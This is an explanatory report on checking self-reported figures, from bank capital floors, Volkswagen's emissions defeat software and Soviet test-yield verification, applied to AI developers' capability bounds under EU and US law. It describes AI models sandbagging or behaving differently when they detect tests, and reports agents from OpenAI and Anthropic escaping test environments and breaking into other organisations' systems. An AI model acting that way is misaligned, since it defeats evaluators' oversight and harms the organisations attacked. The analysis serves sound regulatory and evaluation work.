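Regulators later limited how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* requires two calculations of risk-weighted assets, the total on which a bank's capital depends. One uses the bank's models, and the other uses only the regulators' standard methods. The bank must use whichever is higher, the first total or 72.5% of the second:

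required total = max(bank's figure, 0.725 × standard figure)

In the Committee's example, the bank's models give 76 and the standard methods give 140. The output floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5, so the bank must use that instead of 76. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, it needs 8.12 in capital instead of 6.08. If it changed its models to produce 60, it would still need 8.12. The floor applies even if the supervisor finds no error in the models.

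The Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* sets the floor at 65% for 2026 and 72.5% from January 2028. Countries apply the standard differently. According to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, the new American proposals do not apply the 72.5% floor to trading risks for which banks may still use their own models.

The floor can also require a bank whose loans really are very safe to hold as much capital as one whose models are wrong. Standard methods put loans into broad categories, which under the earlier rules gave banks a reason to choose the riskiest loans in each category, because these paid more interest for the same capital. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports, from the Committee's data for the end of 2021, that the floor would determine the capital requirement for almost a quarter of banks by 2028.

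### Volkswagen's diesel engines

American carmakers and importers test their own cars' emissions and submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. During a test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, which had a strict limit on nitrogen oxides. Controlling these gases all the time would have used more fuel or more exhaust-cleaning fluid, and put more strain on some parts.

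Volkswagen installed software that detected the official emissions test from the car's steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During the test the car runs on rollers, so the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. At other times it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The laboratory measured the emissions correctly, but the result did not apply to normal driving.

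The discovery came from outside the regulatory system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hoped to show that diesel cars built for the American limits were clean on the road. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three cars with portable equipment that measured exhaust during ordinary driving. In May 2014, they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed the standard test in a California Air Resources Board laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road.

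The road results alone did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Hills, traffic and hard acceleration raise emissions, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update in December 2014. The California regulators then retested the cars on the road and with modified laboratory tests. Emissions were still far too high, and none of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the results.

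The regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company gave a better explanation. In September 2015, about 16 months after the researchers published their results, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained the software. Around 11 million cars worldwide had it, and the affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

That month, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions it would not announce in advance. The European Union, which had been preparing road tests before the scandal, required them for new types of car from September 2017. At first it let diesel cars emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. It later lowered this to 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 milligrams. The allowance covered errors in the portable equipment and gave carmakers time to adapt, but it also let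 them sell cars that exceeded the laboratory limit on the road.

Volkswagen's software is the closest parallel to an AI model that sandbags when its input looks like an evaluation. In both cases, repeating the official test would only measure more precisely how the system behaves when it detects a test.

### Estimating Soviet nuclear tests from outside

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited the yield, or explosive energy, of underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for years, but both said they would comply. A larger test could help a country develop more powerful weapons, so each worried that the other would exceed the limit. The Soviet Union published almost no yields, so American scientists had to estimate them from seismic waves recorded at stations thousands of kilometres away.

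The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, explains the method. Seismologists measure the height of the first waves to arrive at each station (A) and the time that one wave takes to pass (T). They calculate a magnitude:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + B

B corrects for the distance from the explosion. They average the magnitudes from many stations and convert the average to a yield. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives this formula for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

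m = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y

A test of exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 4.48 + 0.79 × 2.176, or about 6.20.

American scientists knew the yields of their own tests, most of which took place in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, while the old, cold rock beneath the Soviet site transmits them well. Sykes estimates the resulting difference in magnitude at 0.3 to 0.4 units for explosions in the same type of rock, and 0.4 to 0.5 in practice, because most American tests took place in softer rock.

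If the difference is 0.4 and the slope is the same, the formula for Nevada is m = 4.08 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y. An analyst who applied it to the Soviet test of magnitude 6.20 would calculate a yield of about 480 kilotons, more than three times the limit, although the test had complied with the treaty. The estimate would be about 360 kilotons if the difference were 0.3, and about 650 if it were 0.5. Even an analyst who corrected for the difference, but used 0.3 when the true value was 0.4, would estimate about 200 kilotons.

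The size of this correction was a major issue in estimating yields, according to Physics Today (1987), and American officials revised their formulas several times. In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. But the next year, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the results were consistent with random error. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, which was no more than random error would produce. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

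The Office explains why random error would do little to hide cheating. Suppose a yield estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95% of cases. A 200-kiloton test would then have about a 21% chance of appearing to be within the limit, and three such tests would have less than a 1% chance of all appearing to comply. Combining different types of seismic wave reduces random error. Three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, would together be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5.

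An error in the geological correction, however, shifts every estimate in the same direction, so adding more tests and stations makes the wrong answer look more certain. To remove the error, scientists needed to measure the yield of at least one explosion at the Soviet site independently.

Under the treaty, both countries would exchange the yields of some calibration tests, but only after ratification. The US Senate had declined to ratify it, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. Many experts also doubted that the exchange would be useful, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

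In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site. The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed the yield. The results are officially secret, but Sykes cites a New York Times report that the Americans measured 115 kilotons for the Soviet test and the Soviets 122. Both figures agreed with the formula that Sykes and a colleague had used to estimate Soviet yields from distant stations. The two governments then negotiated new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

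Sykes also used the seismic method to check yields that Soviet scientists published in 1989 for some tests from before the treaty. When he fitted a formula without these yields, the three largest lay very close to it. The formula given above, which includes them, differs very little. He also found that the correction varied across the Soviet site, so an estimate more accurate than a factor of 1.4 required different formulas for different parts of it.

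### What the same checks would need for AI

Regulators could try all these methods on an AI developer's upper bounds, but they may lack some of what made them work elsewhere.

| Check | What it needs | What AI regulators may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with outcomes | Many results that the firm cannot hide | Records of what people later achieved with each model |
| Unannounced or altered tests | Access to the product in its normal state | A test that neither the developer nor the model can recognise |
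| Independent recalculation | The firm's data, or a second estimate of the same quantity | Access to the model, and staff who are as skilled as the developer's |
| Calibration on site | A case in which the right answer is known | Models whose full ability is known |
| A floor | A standard measure that the firm's own tests cannot lower | A measure that stays accurate as methods improve |

Comparing bounds with outcomes would be a much weaker check than it is in banking, because there are so few bounds. Suppose a developer has stated twenty upper bounds at 95% confidence, and a regulator objects if people later exceed four or more. If the bounds are as reliable as the developer says and fail independently, the regulator will object wrongly less than 2% of the time. But if one bound in five is too low, the regulator will still fail to object about 41% of the time. The failures may also not be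 independent, since one new scaffold could let people exceed several bounds at once. And attackers who succeed rarely report it, whereas a bank's losses appear in its accounts.

To check whether a model recognises tests, a regulator could give it the payroll task in two forms, one labelled as a safety evaluation and the other presented as routine company work. If it succeeded in 2 of 50 labelled runs and 15 of 50 disguised ones, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference. The comparison would not expose a model that underperformed in both. A disguised test is also harder to arrange than a road test. Anyone can rent a car and drive it away, but a closed model runs on servers where its developer can see every request. A regulator could avoid special treatment by buying an ordinary account under another name, but it would then be testing the model with its safeguards on.

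German researchers could check banks' assessments independently by using the central bank's register of loans, in which several banks had assessed the same company. An AI regulator could do something similar by having two teams estimate a bound for the same model without seeing each other's results. A large difference would show that at least one was wrong. Agreement would be less informative if both teams used the same scaffolds, just as combining three seismic methods improves an estimate only if their errors are independent.

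Calibration might be easier to adapt than the other checks. The makers of a password-locked model know how much ability it hides. A regulator could give such a model to a developer's testers without the password, ask them for an upper bound on its ability, and compare that bound with the hidden ability. Before relying on the result, the regulator would have to consider whether the testers would do equally well on a model that had not been locked artificially. The early formulas for Soviet yields rested on a similar assumption, later proved wrong, that results from one test site would hold at another.

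Calibration should also include models known to be weak, to detect overestimates. A regulator that tested models on simulated networks without active defenders, like AISI's, could overestimate what a model would do to a real company. Running more attempts would not correct this, just as adding seismic stations did not correct the estimates of Soviet yields. If a test indicated that even a small, old model could break into well-defended networks, the regulator would know that the test was too easy.

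A floor would limit what a developer could gain from a low result. Suppose a regulator assumes by default that models of a certain size succeed at the payroll task 20% of the time. With a floor of 72.5% of that figure, a developer would have to provide safeguards suitable for a success rate of at least 14.5%, even if its own tests gave an upper bound of 1%. The regulator would not need to find the flaw in those tests. But it would need good grounds for the 20%, and it would have to revise the figure often as small models improved. Developers whose models really were safe would also have to pay for unnecessary safeguards.

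Finally, a regulator must be able to act on what it finds. Bank supervisors can raise a bank's capital requirement or forbid it to use a model. Volkswagen made its admission to the American regulators only after they withheld approval for its new cars. If an AI regulator cannot delay a release or require more safeguards, a developer can dispute an unfavourable result for as long as Volkswagen did. The developer may have replaced the model by then.

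## How AI regulators check what developers tell them

Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand a developer's evidence for an upper bound on what a model can do, run its own tests on the model and have it taken off the market. The office has had these powers since 2 August 2026. American rules rely more on what developers publish and, in Illinois, on outside auditors.

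### A presumption that the developer must rebut

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that bring these duties. It does not have to test the model first.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers usually know early, because they reserve computing capacity well before training, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that peak, reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 days.

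The developer can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. The argument is therefore a kind of rule-out claim. If the Commission finds it insufficiently supported, the duties apply without the Commission having to show that the model is dangerous.

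The burden of proof matters because test results often cannot settle whether a model is dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at a 1% success rate, and a model succeeds once in 100 attempts. The 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so neither the developer nor the Commission can show which side of 1% the rate is on. The developer loses because Article 52 puts the burden of proof on it.

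The deadline makes the rebuttal even harder. If the developer has to notify before training ends, it has no finished model to test and must rely on forecasts based on smaller or earlier models.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has to give the facts and its reasons. In these cases, the Commission has to justify the designation using criteria in an annex to the Act. A developer that disagrees can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new and objective reasons.

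### What the Code of Practice asks of the tests

The Act contains little detail on how to test a model. The details are in the Code of Practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a developer that has not signed can show compliance by other adequate means.

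Developers that sign the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation. They have to reduce the risk that a test misses some of the model's ability or that the model deceives its testers, and their elicitation must match what realistic attackers could manage. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also add a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past and later gains in capability. The Code does not set the size of this margin, so the AI Office would have to argue case by case that a margin was too small.

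Developers must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if they show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exemption allows the kind of comparison OpenAI made between gpt-oss and o3.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the AI Act. But Article 55, which contains the duties for these models, requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing without specifying that outsiders must do it. A developer that had not signed the Code could argue that thorough internal tests were enough, and the Commission would then have to persuade a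 court otherwise.

Each developer that signs sends the AI Office a report on its model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help the Office understand a test but would rarely expose a missing success. If three of 300 runs had succeeded, five random samples would include one of them only about 5% of the time.

### From a question to a fine

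The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those are not enough. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The developer must answer and is responsible for errors and omissions, even if its lawyers wrote the reply.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel.

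*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission demand access to a model's parameters, its source code and the servers it runs on. This access can extend to everything the developer's own employees may use. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, which probably rules out tight caps on the number of requests. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of its tests, so the developer can't see the tasks and prepare the model for them. A model that recognises tests on its own could still behave differently during them.

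These powers go well beyond the access that outside evaluators have negotiated with developers, but the Commission also needs people who can use them. When it appoints an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract in at least the previous 12 months with an AI developer, even one that is not under investigation. METR and Apollo Research, which agreed in November to examine models at OpenAI, would have to disclose that work. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but a strict reading would rule out many of the few organisations with the right experience.

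Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If its evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, it can also request measures to reduce that risk. In urgent cases, it can block a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a serious risk of harm and the evidence appears at first sight to show an infringement.

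Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, refusing information or access, giving misleading answers or ignoring a requested measure, if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

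The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The long period helps when evidence against an upper bound arrives late, but results obtained with a scaffold that did not exist at the time would not show that the developer was negligent.

### The first four months

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week.

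One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler notes that the Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about some other AI systems, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to reply.

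In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. With the environments and the adviser, the Commission could eventually calculate an upper bound itself, but setting up the environments does not show that it has the skill to elicit a model's full ability.

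The Commission later asked about the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* dates these questions to 6 November, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who place the contact in October. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

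Any regulator that depends on a developer's records has a problem, because a company cannot report a success it has not noticed. Fines for misleading answers do not help the company find one.

Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had imposed no fines, and none of its announcements suggested that it had tested either company's models under Article 92.

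Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that arise from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption is broad, the AI Office might have no power to check upper bounds on models that a company uses only internally.

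### Whether anyone recalculates the figure elsewhere

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds in the circumstances. A claim that a model lacks a certain capability would therefore not necessarily break the law if it proved false, and nobody outside the company has to check the claim before release.

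New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on similar disclosures. It creates a state office to oversee developers, but does not require the office or anyone else to repeat the developers' tests.

Two other California bills addressed this gap. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. A certifying body could have recalculated a bound, but developers would have decided whether to seek certification and would have had a reason to choose a lenient body. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, which would have made auditors easier to hold responsible but would not have required developers to hire them.

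Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without running the model, so an audit may still leave the company's capability estimate unchecked.

The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has no legal force, according to the Associated Press.

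Britain's AI Security Institute makes its own estimates by running models on computer networks it has built, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. But it has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so it depends on the developer's agreement.

| Rule or body | Who outside the developer checks | Whether they recalculate the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | If the Office decides to evaluate the model |
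| California SB 53 | Nobody has to | No |
| New York RAISE Act | A state office oversees disclosures | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor, every year from 2028 | Only if the audit includes new tests |
| White House accord | An auditor, by voluntary commitment | Only if the company agrees |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Yes, for models that developers share |

### One claim in Brussels and in Illinois

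Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it in Europe and Illinois. The model has failed to break into any of 300 randomly generated payroll networks. The developer claims that the model breaks into at most 1% of such networks, and uses this claim to justify light safeguards.

In Europe, the developer first has to notify the Commission. The developer could cite the 300 failures to rebut the presumption, but they cover one task, while the presumption concerns every systemic risk. The Commission would probably reject the argument, and could do so without running its own test. The developer then has to assess the model's risks, and its 1% upper bound becomes part of that assessment.

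If the AI Office doubts the figure, it can ask for the log of every run, the scaffolds, the budget per attempt and the prompts the developer tried and abandoned. The developer risks a fine if it leaves out successful runs. Suppose the logs are complete but show only one simple scaffold. The Office decides the logs are insufficient and appoints experts, who receive the model's parameters and spend a month improving the setup. They then test the model on 100 new networks, and it succeeds on six.

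If the true rate were 1%, six or more successes would occur only about once in 2,000 such tests. The 95% interval for the new result is roughly 2.2% to 12.6%, so the developer's figure does not hold for the improved setup. That figure may be correct for the scaffold the developer used, but the safeguards have to protect against attackers who can use the better one.

The Commission now has evidence to support a request for stronger safeguards, though it must still show that the higher success rate is a serious concern across the Union. Imposing a fine could be harder, because an upper bound that proves too low is not an offence in itself. The Commission would have to show that the developer was at least negligent, for example because other companies were already using better scaffolds. If the developer had signed the Code, its promise of state-of-the-art elicitation would help the Commission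 show this.

If all 100 of the experts' attempts had failed, the Commission would have had no new evidence against the developer's 1% figure, but it would not have confirmed the figure either.

Illinois would not require an audit of a claim made in early 2027 until 2028, when the developer may already have released a stronger model. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its published policy would find that it had carried out the 300 runs it promised. That auditor would fault the developer for the weak scaffold only if the policy required a better one. An auditor who could run new tests might find the six successes, as the experts in Europe did.

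If the developer rejected the auditor's findings, the state would have to decide whether to act. In an American civil case, the party seeking a penalty normally has to prove the violation, so uncertainty about the success rate would favour the developer. In Europe, that uncertainty favours the Commission when the developer is trying to rebut the presumption, but favours the developer once the Commission seeks a fine.

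### Is compute a good enough proxy?

If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, it could not require testing until a test had already shown those capabilities. The developer would run that first test and would gain from a low score. A threshold based on training compute avoids this problem because the developer knows how much compute a model uses before training ends, and the chips, electricity and time involved leave records that are harder to adjust than the prompt in a capability test. Even a rough outside estimate can be precise enough to show that a model is above the threshold.

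The presumption also does less harm when it wrongly covers a harmless model above the threshold than when it misses a dangerous one below it. A developer whose harmless model is covered has to do tests and paperwork but can still sell the model, while the developer of a dangerous model that is missed may avoid the extra duties entirely.

The objection to compute thresholds is that compute is only loosely related to what a model can do. As training methods and scaffolds improve, a model well below a threshold can exceed the abilities that justified the threshold. And a large model trained badly or for a narrow purpose may not be dangerous at all.

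Article 51 lets the European Commission change the threshold as technology develops, but whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. The Commission's published Q&A describes models with systemic risk as the most advanced at a given time, or those with an equivalent impact. To keep selecting the most advanced models, the Commission would have to raise the threshold as companies use more compute, but to cover every model that could, for example, break into a company's network, it would have to lower the threshold as training improves. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act writes this kind of uncertainty into law by making systemic risk a flexible category instead of settling what it means. Flexibility lets the Commission respond to new evidence, but a developer near the threshold cannot be sure how much it must prove.

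For models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the case for the presumption is stronger than the objection to it, because a developer can still present evidence about the model itself. But being below the threshold is not evidence that a model is safe. For models below it, the Act relies on the Commission or its scientific panel to notice a problem. They are most likely to notice one in open-weight models and public products, which outsiders can test. A small model that a company keeps on its own servers could go unexamined for much longer.
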